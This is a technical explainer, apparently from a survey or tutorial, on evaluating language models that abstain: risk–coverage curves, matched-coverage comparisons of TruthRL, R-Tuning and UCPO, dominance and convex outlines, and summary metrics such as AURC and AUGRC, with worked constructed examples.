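The extremes are unlikely, since a confidence score would have to rank answers almost exactly backwards to withhold only the right ones. If we assume that each model's confidence is at least as good as chance, GPT-4o would answer between 25.1% and 38.2% of questions correctly at 65% coverage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would answer between 28.9% and 44.0% correctly at 99% coverage, because its extra answers would be no more accurate than the ones it chose to give. Both ranges still include the other model's result.

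A single point limits the curve more tightly at nearby coverages. At 95% coverage, GPT-4o's correct rate must be between 34.2% and 38.2%, whatever confidence score is used. The range widens by one percentage point for every point of coverage removed, until one end reaches a limit such as zero. For two models with coverages of 97% and 99%, the missing curves can change the comparison by only two points, but the coverages of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 34 points.

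Wei and colleagues collected some of the data needed to fill the gap. They plotted accuracy against how often an answer recurs in 100 samples, dividing the answers into 30 groups of roughly equal size, much like Model X's five blocks. Adding up the groups from the most frequent answers to the least would give a curve for GPT-4o, with agreement among the samples as the confidence score. The curve might not end at exactly 38.2%, because the graded answer would be the most common of 100 and the prompt also asked for a confidence percentage.

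## Comparing a single point with a curve at the same coverage

In the invented example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the second model has the higher accuracy (72% versus 4.95%), but the first has the lower incorrect rate (0.05% versus 8%). Both differences come mostly from how often the models answer, so neither score shows which model is better at abstaining.

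A tester can correct for different abstention rates by comparing the models at the same coverage, which requires a curve for only one of them. If one model answers only 5% of the questions and the other has a confidence score, the tester can raise the second model's acceptance threshold until it also answers 5%, then compare the two risks. This is useful because some developers now train models to abstain, and such a model has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single operating point. The tester counts the answers that model gives and keeps the same number of the other model's most confident answers, choosing at random among any that tie at the cut-off.

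When two models have the same coverage, the tester's choice of score doesn't affect which one ranks higher. With A fixed, each extra right answer means one fewer wrong answer, so the model with the higher C also has the lower I, the lower risk, the higher F-score and the higher penalty score for every L. In the coverage–correct plane, the two models' dots are on the same vertical line, and the upper one is better.

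The method works for any system that has no threshold. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, fine-tuned several versions of a model on the same data. Their system gives an answer only if the lowest probability any version assigns to it is higher than the highest probability any version assigns to an alternative. They report accuracy up to 19 percentage points higher than that of competing methods at a fixed coverage. But a lower risk at matched coverage could mean a system is better at choosing when to abstain, or just that its answers are better.

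### Separating better answers from better abstentions

Zhang and colleagues separate the two explanations with an exact formula. It applies when both systems come from the same starting model, which first answers every question. In the notation used here, the risk at coverage A is:

Risk = r₀ / A − G_ans − ((1 − A) / A) × G_dis

- r₀ is the share of all questions that the starting model gets wrong when it answers everything.
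- G_ans is answering ability. It is the number of wrong answers that become right, minus the number of right answers that become wrong, divided by the number of answers given.
- G_dis is distinguishing ability. It is the share of the withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong.

Risk is the number of wrong answers given divided by the total number of answers given. The number of wrong answers given is the starting model's wrong answers, minus the net number that training corrected, minus the wrong ones that the system withheld. At the same coverage, r₀ / A and (1 − A) / A are the same for both systems, so any gap in risk must come from G_ans or G_dis. A filter doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero.

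### Three ways to train a model to abstain

Zhang and colleagues compared filters to models trained with R-Tuning, TruthRL or UCPO. They measured risk at matched coverage for all three methods but applied the formula only to TruthRL.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a set of training questions. They then fine-tuned it on the reference answers, adding "I am sure" to the questions it had got right and "I am unsure" to the others. In testing, they counted every "unsure" reply as an abstention, which gives one operating point. They also ranked the answers by a confidence score, so R-Tuning can give a curve as well.

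In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) train models with reinforcement learning. The model gives several responses to each training question, and each response earns +1, 0 or −1, as in the penalty score with L = 1. Training makes responses that score above the average for their question more likely. They tested the method on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correct minus incorrect rose from 5.3 to 37.2, and the incorrect rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

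They attribute the improvement to the model being better at recognising what it doesn't know. Its coverage fell from 92.3% to 76.0% (calculated from the published shares), but the share of all questions it answered correctly rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A filter can only remove answers, so at least some of the improvement must have come from better answers.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UCPO* that a fixed reward for abstaining can fail in two ways during training. If most responses to a question are right, an abstention scores below the group's average, so training discourages it. If few are right, abstaining becomes an easy way to earn reward, and the model may stop trying to answer. UCPO compares answers only with other answers, and sets the reward for abstaining from the shares of right, wrong and abstaining responses in the group.

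Zeng and colleagues judged UCPO by its accuracy on attempted questions and its F-score, but these scores can leave it unclear which method is better. On MMLU-Redux2, a multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 81.1% of its attempted questions right with UCPO and 78.9% with a fixed reward of 0.5. From the two published scores, we can calculate that it attempted 74.0% of the questions with UCPO and 82.9% with the fixed reward. A filter that cut the fixed-reward model's coverage to 74.0% would raise its accuracy to UCPO's level if about 60% of the withheld answers were right, and above it if fewer were.

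### Where TruthRL's advantage came from

Zhang and colleagues used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are ordinary instruction-tuned models, and Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model. The models answered questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA without documents or web search. Each model had a separate training run for each dataset, nine runs in total, on 5,000 or 10,000 questions per run.

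On TriviaQA, the TruthRL version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 72.7% of the questions. The table compares it with the starting model, filtered to the same coverage using semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Per 1,000 questions | Filter on the starting model | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's wrong answers | 398 | 398 |
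| Questions withheld | 273 | 273 |
| Withheld questions the starting model got wrong | 237 | 235 |
| Wrong answers put right (net) | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong answers left | 161 | 118 |
| Risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

The two systems were almost equally good at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL had the lower risk because it had learned to answer 45 more questions correctly.

The averages over the nine pairs show the same pattern. TruthRL's G_dis was 84.3%, so about five in six of its abstentions were on questions that the starting model had got wrong. The filter matched this with semantic entropy (84.6%), but not with P(True) (74.8%) or token probabilities (59.5%). Testing only token probabilities would have made TruthRL look much better at abstaining. TruthRL's average risk was still 4.4 points lower than the semantic entropy filter's, but its better answers account for 5.1 points, more than the whole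 gap.

Equal averages can hide differences that matter at low coverage, where G_dis has more weight in the formula. On PopQA, the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B answered only 20% of the questions, so each point of G_dis changed the risk by about four points. The filter's G_dis was one point higher, which outweighed TruthRL's better answers and gave the filter a risk of 28.5%, compared with 31.5% for TruthRL. The filter had the lower risk in only this one of the nine pairs.

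G_dis also has a weakness as a measure of abstention, because it counts the starting model's mistakes rather than the trained model's. If TruthRL training teaches the model the answer to a question but the model abstains anyway, G_dis still counts the abstention as correct. Measuring how often this happens would require making the trained model answer the questions it skipped.

In the R-Tuning study, Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared a version of their method with ordinary fine-tuning followed by a filter based on agreement across ten samples. They expected the filter to do better because it measured uncertainty on the test questions. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 94.4 with R-Tuning and 87.9 with the filter on a measure that averages precision over all thresholds. They found that R-Tuning had improved the answers as well as the confidence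 scores.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If better answers explain TruthRL's lead, a model trained only to answer correctly might match it once a filter is added. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then adding a filter, a method they call TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). The training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. At matched coverage, filtering the trained model gave lower risk than filtering the starting model in 81 of 90 comparisons.

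The table shows the average risk over the nine pairs. Both filters use a probe of the model's internal activations. Each row uses the coverage of the model trained to abstain.

| Method that sets the coverage | Trained to abstain | Starting model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
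| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training with a probe had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. That average advantage came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where the method had a lower risk in all nine comparisons, by 5.05 points on average. On the two instruction-tuned models, it had a lower risk in eight of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The comparisons also overlap, because each of nine pairs was tested with three versions of TruthRL that had similar coverages.

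With semantic entropy instead of a probe, the average advantage over TruthRL was only 0.17 points. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, especially for Llama. The probe remained more reliable because the team fitted a new one after training. The method therefore depends on a suitable confidence score.

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than a filter on the untrained starting model, which suggests that training a model to abstain isn't always worthwhile. But Zhang and colleagues ran their own versions of both methods, and Zeng and colleagues had developed UCPO on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On PopQA, the UCPO version of Qwen3-8B got 71.6% of its answers wrong, compared with 51.6% for a filter with semantic entropy. This poor result may reflect a mismatch between UCPO and PopQA's questions more than a general problem with training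 for abstention.

Grading errors probably don't explain the results. The grader agreed with human graders on 91% of 300 sampled outputs, and 25 of the 27 disagreements were correct answers that it marked wrong. These errors were spread almost evenly across the starting, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models, so they would have raised the measured risk of all three.

The study is a preprint from October 2026. It covers only short factual questions, and its models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each comparison also holds only at the coverage where the trained abstainer operated. A filtered model that does better at that coverage could do worse at another, if the abstainer could be run there too.

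### Why retraining gave no curve

A developer could try to get more operating points by retraining the model with different rewards. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above (1 + r) / 2. Setting r to −0.5, 0 and +0.5 puts this threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%, so coverage should fall as the reward for abstaining rises. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same reasoning to present the penalty for errors as a "control knob", set at 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help.

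In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing the reward had little effect. Coverage varied by less than five points across the three rewards in eight of the nine pairs. The table shows three of these pairs. Its last row shows results from Wei, Yang and colleagues on CRAG with retrieved documents, with coverage calculated from their abstention rates.

| Model and test | Coverage at −0.5 | Coverage at 0 | Coverage at +0.5 |
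|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 73.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 50.1% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PopQA | 38.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CRAG | 84.6% | 76.0% | 66.3% |

Llama on PopQA was the only pair with a wider range of coverage, but the model answered more as the reward for abstaining rose, the opposite of what was expected. On CRAG, coverage fell 18 points as the reward rose, as expected, and risk fell from 31.8% to 25.5% and then 23.8% (calculated from the published shares). The three training runs therefore gave a rough curve with three points.

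Zeng and colleagues also report large changes in coverage. In training, they gave a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a right one and a fixed value in between for an abstention. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, raising the abstention reward from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.8 cut Llama's coverage from about 69% to 28% and then 13% (calculated from the published precision and F-scores). On easier tasks, the models almost never abstained under the fixed rewards. Retraining can therefore change coverage, but a developer can't predict by how much, and each attempt needs another training run.

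Zhang and colleagues cite *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) to explain why a model that has started to abstain on everything can get stuck. If p is the model's probability of answering, each training step changes its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost always abstains. Training usually also pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour, but this pull shrinks by the same factor.

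Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a set of questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

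Che and colleagues' theory only partly explains the narrow ranges. It predicts that models will move towards abstaining on everything, but the TruthRL models that Zhang and colleagues trained still answered between 19% and 92% of the questions. The predicted collapse can also happen only if answering every question scores worse than always abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got about 60% of TriviaQA right before training, so it met this condition only at the reward of +0.5, yet its coverage was nearly the same at all three rewards. Che and colleagues say that TruthRL's reported success doesn't contradict their theory, because its training questions may not have met the condition.

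Another result in the same paper by Che and colleagues fits better. TruthRL subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare in a group, this division removes the effect of the chosen penalty, so the model learns as if the penalty were 1.

Suppose four of five responses abstain and one is wrong. An abstention is only 0.1 points better than a wrong answer if it earns −0.9, and 1.5 points better if it earns +0.5. After the division, each abstention scores +0.5 and the wrong answer −2 in both cases. The reward for abstaining makes a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

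At a reward of exactly −1, abstentions and wrong answers earn the same, so this group would not move the model toward either. That matches a first set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which Zhang and colleagues found that the models answered almost everything at −1. Coverage dropped sharply at −0.9 and changed little between −0.9 and 0. By the break-even rule, a reward of −0.9 should have stopped only guesses with less than a 5% chance of being right. No one has tested whether the division caused the drop in these runs, but it would explain why coverage fell so suddenly and then changed so little.

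### Filtering a model that already abstains

Adding a filter to the trained abstainer gives more operating points without retraining. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B, using a probe fitted only to the answers the model gave. Because a filter can only remove answers, the curve stops at the model's native coverage, which was 78% on TriviaQA, 50% on Natural Questions and 20% on PopQA.

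Within that range, the combination's curve on TriviaQA almost coincided with that of the accuracy-trained model with a probe. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination was sometimes better at low coverage, while the accuracy-trained model was better near the upper end of the range. The accuracy-trained model did better on all three tests at TruthRL's native coverage, but that comparison is not enough to tell which is better for someone who wants only a few very reliable answers.

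Prompting the trained model to guess might recover some of the missing answers, as a similar prompt did for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Zhang and colleagues used an answer-only prompt for the starting and accuracy-trained models, but they ran TruthRL only with a prompt that allowed "I don't know", so its performance at higher coverage is unknown.

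## When one curve beats another everywhere, and when curves cross

Comparing two systems at one coverage doesn't tell us how they compare at another. If we have the full curve for each, we can check whether the same system has the lower risk at every coverage.

### Dominance between curves

Let C(a) be the share of all questions that a system answers correctly when its acceptance threshold gives coverage a. One curve dominates another if its C(a) is at least as high at every coverage and higher at some. Because each comparison is made at equal coverage, this is equivalent to its risk never being higher and sometimes being lower. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe a better method as one with lower risk across coverage levels.

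Suppose Model Z answers the same 100 questions as Model X, the constructed example from earlier. With each model's answers split into five blocks of 20, from most to least confident, Z gets 19, 17, 13, 9 and 5 right, while X got 19, 15, 9, 5 and 2.

| Coverage (A) | X correct (C) | Z correct (C) | X risk | Z risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 19% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 34% | 36% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
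| 60% | 43% | 49% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| 80% | 48% | 58% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 63% | 50.0% | 37.0% |

The two models tie at 20% coverage and Z is ahead at all the others, so Z dominates X.

Readers could easily conclude the opposite from published scores. Suppose X's developer ships X with a threshold that gives 40% coverage, while Z's developer ships Z with no threshold, so Z answers everything. The last column shows how Z would do at X's coverage.

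| Score | X as shipped (40%) | Z as shipped (100%) | Z at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, C | 34% | 63% | 36% |
| F-score | 48.6% | 63.0% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions, C / A | 85% | 63% | 90% |
| Penalty score, L = 3 | 16 | −48 | 24 |

X as shipped wins on accuracy among attempted questions and on the penalty score, even though Z is never worse at the same coverage. If the three-point penalty for a wrong answer is realistic and nobody can change either model's settings, X is the better choice, as both scores indicate. But only the curves show that Z is the better choice for anyone who can add a threshold to it.

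### Why dominance settles the question for every penalty

A model that dominates another also has at least as good a best score at every penalty, if each model may use its own best threshold. With penalty L, the score at coverage a is:

S = C(a) − L × (a − C(a)) = (1 + L) × C(a) − L × a

Suppose Z dominates X. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let a* be the coverage at which X gets its best score with penalty L.
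2. At a*, the term L × a* is the same for both models, and Z has at least as many right answers. Z's score at a* is therefore at least X's best score.
3. Z's best score is at least as high as its score at a*, so it is also at least as high as X's best score.

In the example, the best scores at L = 3 are 24 for Z and 16 for X. They are 38 and 28 at L = 1, and 63 and 50 at L = 0. The proof assumes only that the score rises with C when coverage is fixed, so it also works for the F-score.

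But Z must be able to operate at a*. A model trained to abstain, whose curve stops at its native coverage, might be better at every coverage it can reach and still lose to a model that scores best when it answers more questions.

The proof also assumes that all wrong answers are equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that if they aren't, two systems can have the same risk at every coverage but differ in usefulness, because they can differ in whether their most confident mistakes are serious or minor. For example, two medical models could have identical curves even if one's most confident error is a drug dose and the other's is the year a hospital opened. The paper also proves that a system can have a better area under its risk–coverage curve than another system and still be less useful.

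### Why the converse can fail

A model can match or beat another model's best score at every penalty without dominating it. Suppose, for example, that Z's confidence score put its second and third blocks in the wrong order, so that the blocks contain 19, 13, 17, 9 and 5 right answers. At 40% coverage, this version of Z gets 32 questions right and X gets 34. X is ahead from just above 20% coverage to 45%, assuming right and wrong answers are evenly mixed within each block.

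But X's best score is not higher than the misordered Z's at any penalty. At L = 3, both have a best score of 16, which Z reaches at either 20% or 60% coverage. At L = 1, Z leads by 38 to 28.

In the coverage–correct plane, points with equal scores under a given penalty lie on a line whose slope is the break-even confidence, t. To find a model's best score, we can slide such a line down from above until it touches the curve. If the curve has a dip, the line will touch points on either side of the dip but never in it. The best scores therefore depend only on the curve's upper concave outline, which is the curve with a straight line drawn across the top of every dip.

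A system can reach the points on that outline by mixing thresholds at random. Suppose a fair coin toss decides, for each question, whether the misordered Z uses its threshold for 20% coverage or the one for 60%. Its average coverage is 40%, and it gets (19 + 49) / 2 = 34 questions right on average, the same as X. If mixing is allowed, the converse also holds: a model whose best score is at least as high as another's at every penalty has an outline at least as high at every coverage.

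Whether a dip matters depends on how people will use the model. Someone with a known penalty would never choose a threshold in the dip, so it doesn't affect them. Someone who needs 40% coverage from a single threshold would lose two right answers by choosing the misordered Z. They could recover those answers with the coin, but fixing the confidence score would be better, because users may reasonably object if the system answers a question one day and declines it the next for no reason.

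The same geometry is well known for two-class classifiers, such as fraud detectors. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fraud cases that a detector catches against the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly flags. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that lines of equal expected cost are straight and parallel in this plot. Their slope depends on the costs of the two kinds of error and on how common fraud is. A classifier is the best choice under some set of costs only if it lies on the upper-left boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. They also prove that any point on this boundary can be achieved by choosing at random between two classifiers with the right probabilities.

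For language models, plotting C against I gives the closest match to their plot, and the lines have slope L. Because A = C + I, the coverage–correct plane is the same picture with one axis slanted, so straight lines stay straight and the outline keeps its shape. But two fraud detectors are tested on the same fraud cases, whereas each language model has its own set of right answers. If each model's confidence score had its own ROC curve, with that model's right answers as the positive cases, the curves would hide that one model has more right answers. Measuring C and I as shares of all questions keeps the comparison fair.

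### Curves that cross

Neither curve has to dominate. The constructed Model Y has 17, 15, 12, 9 and 5 right answers in its blocks.

| Coverage (A) | X correct (C) | Y correct (C) | X risk | Y risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 17% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 34% | 32% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 60% | 43% | 44% | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| 80% | 48% | 53% | 40.0% | 33.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 58% | 50.0% | 42.0% |

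X is ahead at low coverage and Y at high coverage. If right and wrong answers are evenly mixed within each block, the curves cross at about 53% coverage, where both models get 40 questions right. The better model therefore depends on the penalty, even when each uses its best threshold.

| Break-even (t) | Penalty (L) | X's best score | Y's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 16 (at 20% or 40% coverage) | 8 (at 20% or 40%) |
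| 0.5 | 1 | 28 (at 40%) | 28 (at 60%) |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 37.3 (at 60% or 80%) | 44 (at 80% or 100%) |

At t = 0.5, X gets its best score at 40% coverage and Y gets an equal best score at 60%, so the tie doesn't happen at the coverage where the curves cross. The line through these two points has a slope of (44 − 34) / 20, or 0.5. It touches both curves from above, so it forms part of their joint outline.

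Someone with access to both models could therefore do better by using both than by using either alone. If a coin toss decides whether each question goes to X at its 40% threshold or Y at its 60% threshold, the pair answers 50% of the questions and gets 39 right on average. At the same coverage, X alone would get 38.5 right and Y alone 38. Provost and Fawcett also point out that a mixture of classifiers can beat every classifier in it. The gain here is tiny and may not justify running two models.

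A third model could beat both X and Y at 50% coverage, with 38.8 right answers on average, and still not be the best choice at any penalty if the rest of its curve is lower. In one of Provost and Fawcett's figures, a whole curve lies inside the outline formed by two others, so it is not optimal under any costs.

### Better ranking against greater knowledge

The curves for X and Y cross because Y gets more answers right, but X's confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. At full coverage, every answer counts regardless of its rank, so Y does better, with 58 right answers to X's 50. At 20% coverage, only the 20 answers with the highest confidence scores count. Both models have far more than 20 right answers, so their risk depends on how many of those answers their scores rank in the top 20.

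The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve of the confidence score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A random score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. If all the answers in a block are treated as tied, X has an AUROC of 0.85 and Y has 0.75.

Better ranking doesn't guarantee a lead at low coverage, though. Model Z dominates X despite having a lower AUROC (0.81). Z has so many more correct answers that, even with a slightly worse ranking, it places at least as many of them near the top as X does.

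Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models for accuracy alone. They made 36 comparisons of models before and after training, using three datasets and four confidence scores. The area under the risk–coverage curve improved in 28 of them, often even though AUROC fell.

Their published risks also contain a real crossing. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions again, before and after this training, with additional coverage levels.

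| Coverage | Semantic entropy, before | Semantic entropy, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 19.8% | 36.9% | 28.2% | 23.8% |
| 32.5% | 34.5% | 40.6% | 38.7% | 31.1% |
| 47.0% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 36.9% |
| 50.6% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 47.1% | 38.6% |
| 51.7% | 46.8% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 39.3% |

With semantic entropy as the confidence score, the untrained model has the lower risk at the two lowest of the five coverages and the trained model has the lower risk at the other three, so the curves cross between 32.5% and 47.0% coverage. The trained model is more accurate overall, but agreement between its samples predicts correctness less well than it did before training. With the refitted probe, the trained model has the lower risk at all five coverages, so a claim that one model dominates another should state which confidence scores were used.

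Curves can cross even when two models have the same accuracy and the same AUROC. Provost and Fawcett describe two ways of ranking 100 cases, half of them positive. The first method puts 20 of the positive cases at the top and shuffles the rest, while the second puts 20 of the negative cases at the bottom and shuffles the rest. We calculate that the first method finds 20 positives among the first 20 cases, and the second about 12 or 13. Among the first 80, the first finds 42 or 43 and the second finds all 50. They are level at 50 cases. If "positive" means "right answer", the methods correspond to two equally accurate models, one whose confidence scores separate out some of its right answers and one whose scores separate out some of its wrong answers.

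Curves seem to cross often, at least for ordinary classifiers. Provost and Fawcett cite Andrew Bradley's study of six kinds of classifier on six medical datasets, in which no classifier dominated the others on any dataset. In their own work with Ron Kohavi, one classifier dominated on only one of ten datasets. These studies date from the 1990s and compared several classifiers at once, which makes it harder for one to beat all the rest. They are a good reason not to assume that a model that leads at one coverage leads at all of them, but they don't establish how often the curves of two language models cross.

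### Turning a curve into one number

Researchers often want a single number for a whole curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. It is the average of the risks calculated after each answer is released, going from most to least confident. A lower AURC is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still calls it a popular summary.

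AURC depends on how many questions a model gets wrong as well as on how it ranks its answers. To judge the ranking alone, Geifman and colleagues subtract the lowest AURC that any confidence score could give with the same answers. The best possible score would release all the right answers before any wrong one. If the risk at full coverage is r, the resulting AURC is approximately:

r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

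Excess AURC is the difference between a model's actual AURC and its lowest possible AURC. Model X has r = 0.5, so its lowest possible AURC is 15.3%. Its actual AURC is 23.8%, so its excess AURC, calculated from the unrounded values, is 8.4 points.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third summary, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). It averages the incorrect rate I, rather than the risk I / A, over all coverages. Since I = A − C, AUGRC equals one half minus the area under the curve in the coverage–correct plane.

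The table gives these summaries for the three constructed models. The areas assume that right and wrong answers are evenly mixed within each block.

| Summary | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk at the five coverages | 27.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| AURC | 23.8% | 25.1% | 16.8% |
| Excess AURC | 8.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% |
| Average incorrect rate at the five coverages | 21.2% | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| AUGRC | 16.2% | 15.0% | 11.3% |
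| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

X and Y have almost the same average risk at the five coverages, so the average doesn't show that their curves cross. X's risk is 10 points lower than Y's at 20% coverage and 8 points higher at 100%. X has the better full AURC because that metric also includes coverages below 20%, where X's risk is much lower, but Y has the better AUGRC. The results differ because each metric weights the coverages differently.

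X has a slightly better excess AURC than Z, even though Z dominates X. This is consistent if excess AURC is only meant to measure ranking, but it makes excess AURC a bad way to choose between models.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to wrong answers with high confidence. Once the system releases a wrong answer, that answer counts in the risk at every later step, and it counts most at the early steps, when there are few other answers to average it with. If a wrong answer is number k in a list of N, it adds the following to AURC:

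(1 / N) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N)

With 100 answers, a wrong answer in first place adds 5.2 points to AURC, one in 50th place adds 0.7, and one in last place adds 0.01. The same errors add 1.0, 0.51 and 0.01 points to AUGRC, because each error raises the incorrect rate by the same amount at its own step and every later one.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the same pattern for very large tests. AURC equals the average error with each wrong answer weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with a confidence score no higher than that answer's. The weights average 1 across all answers. An error at the median confidence score has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, and the weights have no upper limit.

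As a result, a system can improve on everything that AURC is supposed to measure and still get a worse AURC. Traub and colleagues construct three rankings of 20 predictions. The third has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than the first, but a better AURC, because the first puts one wrong answer near the top. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they also found that one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, largely because of four confident errors out of 446. The photographs behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

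The labelling problem also affects factual tests, since some of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If a model confidently gives the right answer but the reference answer is wrong, AURC counts it as a confident error, the kind it penalizes most.

Excess AURC has the same problem with confident errors, and *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that it doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy either. A random confidence score has an AURC equal to the error rate r, so its excess is −(1 − r) × ln(1 − r). This is 34.7% for a model that gets half its answers wrong and 9.5% for one that gets a tenth wrong, though the two confidence scores are equally useless. The paper proposes dividing the excess by its value for a random score, so that random ranking always gets 1 and perfect ranking gets 0. Traub and colleagues reply that this only rescales AURC, so the extra weight on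 confident errors remains.

AUGRC follows directly from accuracy and AUROC. If acc is the accuracy at full coverage, then:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

The area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) is half the chance that, of two randomly chosen answers, both are wrong or only the more confident one is. It lies between 0 and 50%, and it always falls when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other is unchanged. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three changed on five of them when AUGRC replaced AURC. The choice of summary therefore matters, but the comparison doesn't show which ranking was more useful.

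The formula also implies that AUGRC and AUROC put two confidence scores in the same order when both scores rank the same model's answers, because the accuracy is then fixed. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis and similar tasks, checked this on its own runs and reported AUROC instead, since AUGRC could not serve as an independent check.

AURC's heavy weighting of errors among a model's most confident answers makes some sense for someone who will only ever use those answers, but choosing a range of coverages and averaging over it would be more direct. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for cases where some coverages are known to be irrelevant.

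If one curve dominates another, its AURC and AUGRC are both lower, because its incorrect rate is never higher at any coverage. The two summaries can disagree only when the curves cross, and then users can't tell from any single number which model is better at the coverage they need. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) says that a policy with a low area is consistently safe at every coverage. But it then describes a policy that is better at coverages of 50% to 70%, worse at 80%, and still has the better area, and says that this happened in one of its experiments. *One Score, Two Decisions* reports a similar conflict in one test, where one confidence score was better over the whole curve but the other was better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, although neither difference was conclusive.

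### How sure we can be about a curve

The left end of a curve is the least certain because it depends on the fewest answers. At 5% coverage, a model answers only 50 questions on a 1,000-question test. If five of those answers are wrong, the risk is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 4 points, and a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. At full coverage, the standard error for the same risk would be just under one point.

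This is inconvenient because people who need very reliable answers want to operate at low coverage, which is also where AURC gives each error the most weight. Zhou and colleagues show that estimates of AURC from a finite test are generally biased, though the bias shrinks as the test grows.

The constructed models show how much data it takes to detect a crossing. With 100 questions, the gap between X's 5% risk and Y's 15% at 20% coverage is about as large as its standard error (9 points, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent). With 1,000 questions and the same rates, both this gap and Y's lead at full coverage would be more than three standard errors. We could then be fairly confident that the curves cross, but we wouldn't know exactly where, because the gap at 60% coverage is only 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.6.

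Testing both models on the same questions helps a great deal. Some questions are hard for every model, so a test with unusually hard questions lowers both curves and has less effect on the gap. Paired resampling makes use of this:

1. Draw questions at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the original test. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
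2. For every question drawn, take both models' answers, grades and confidence scores.
3. Sort each model's answers again and draw both curves.
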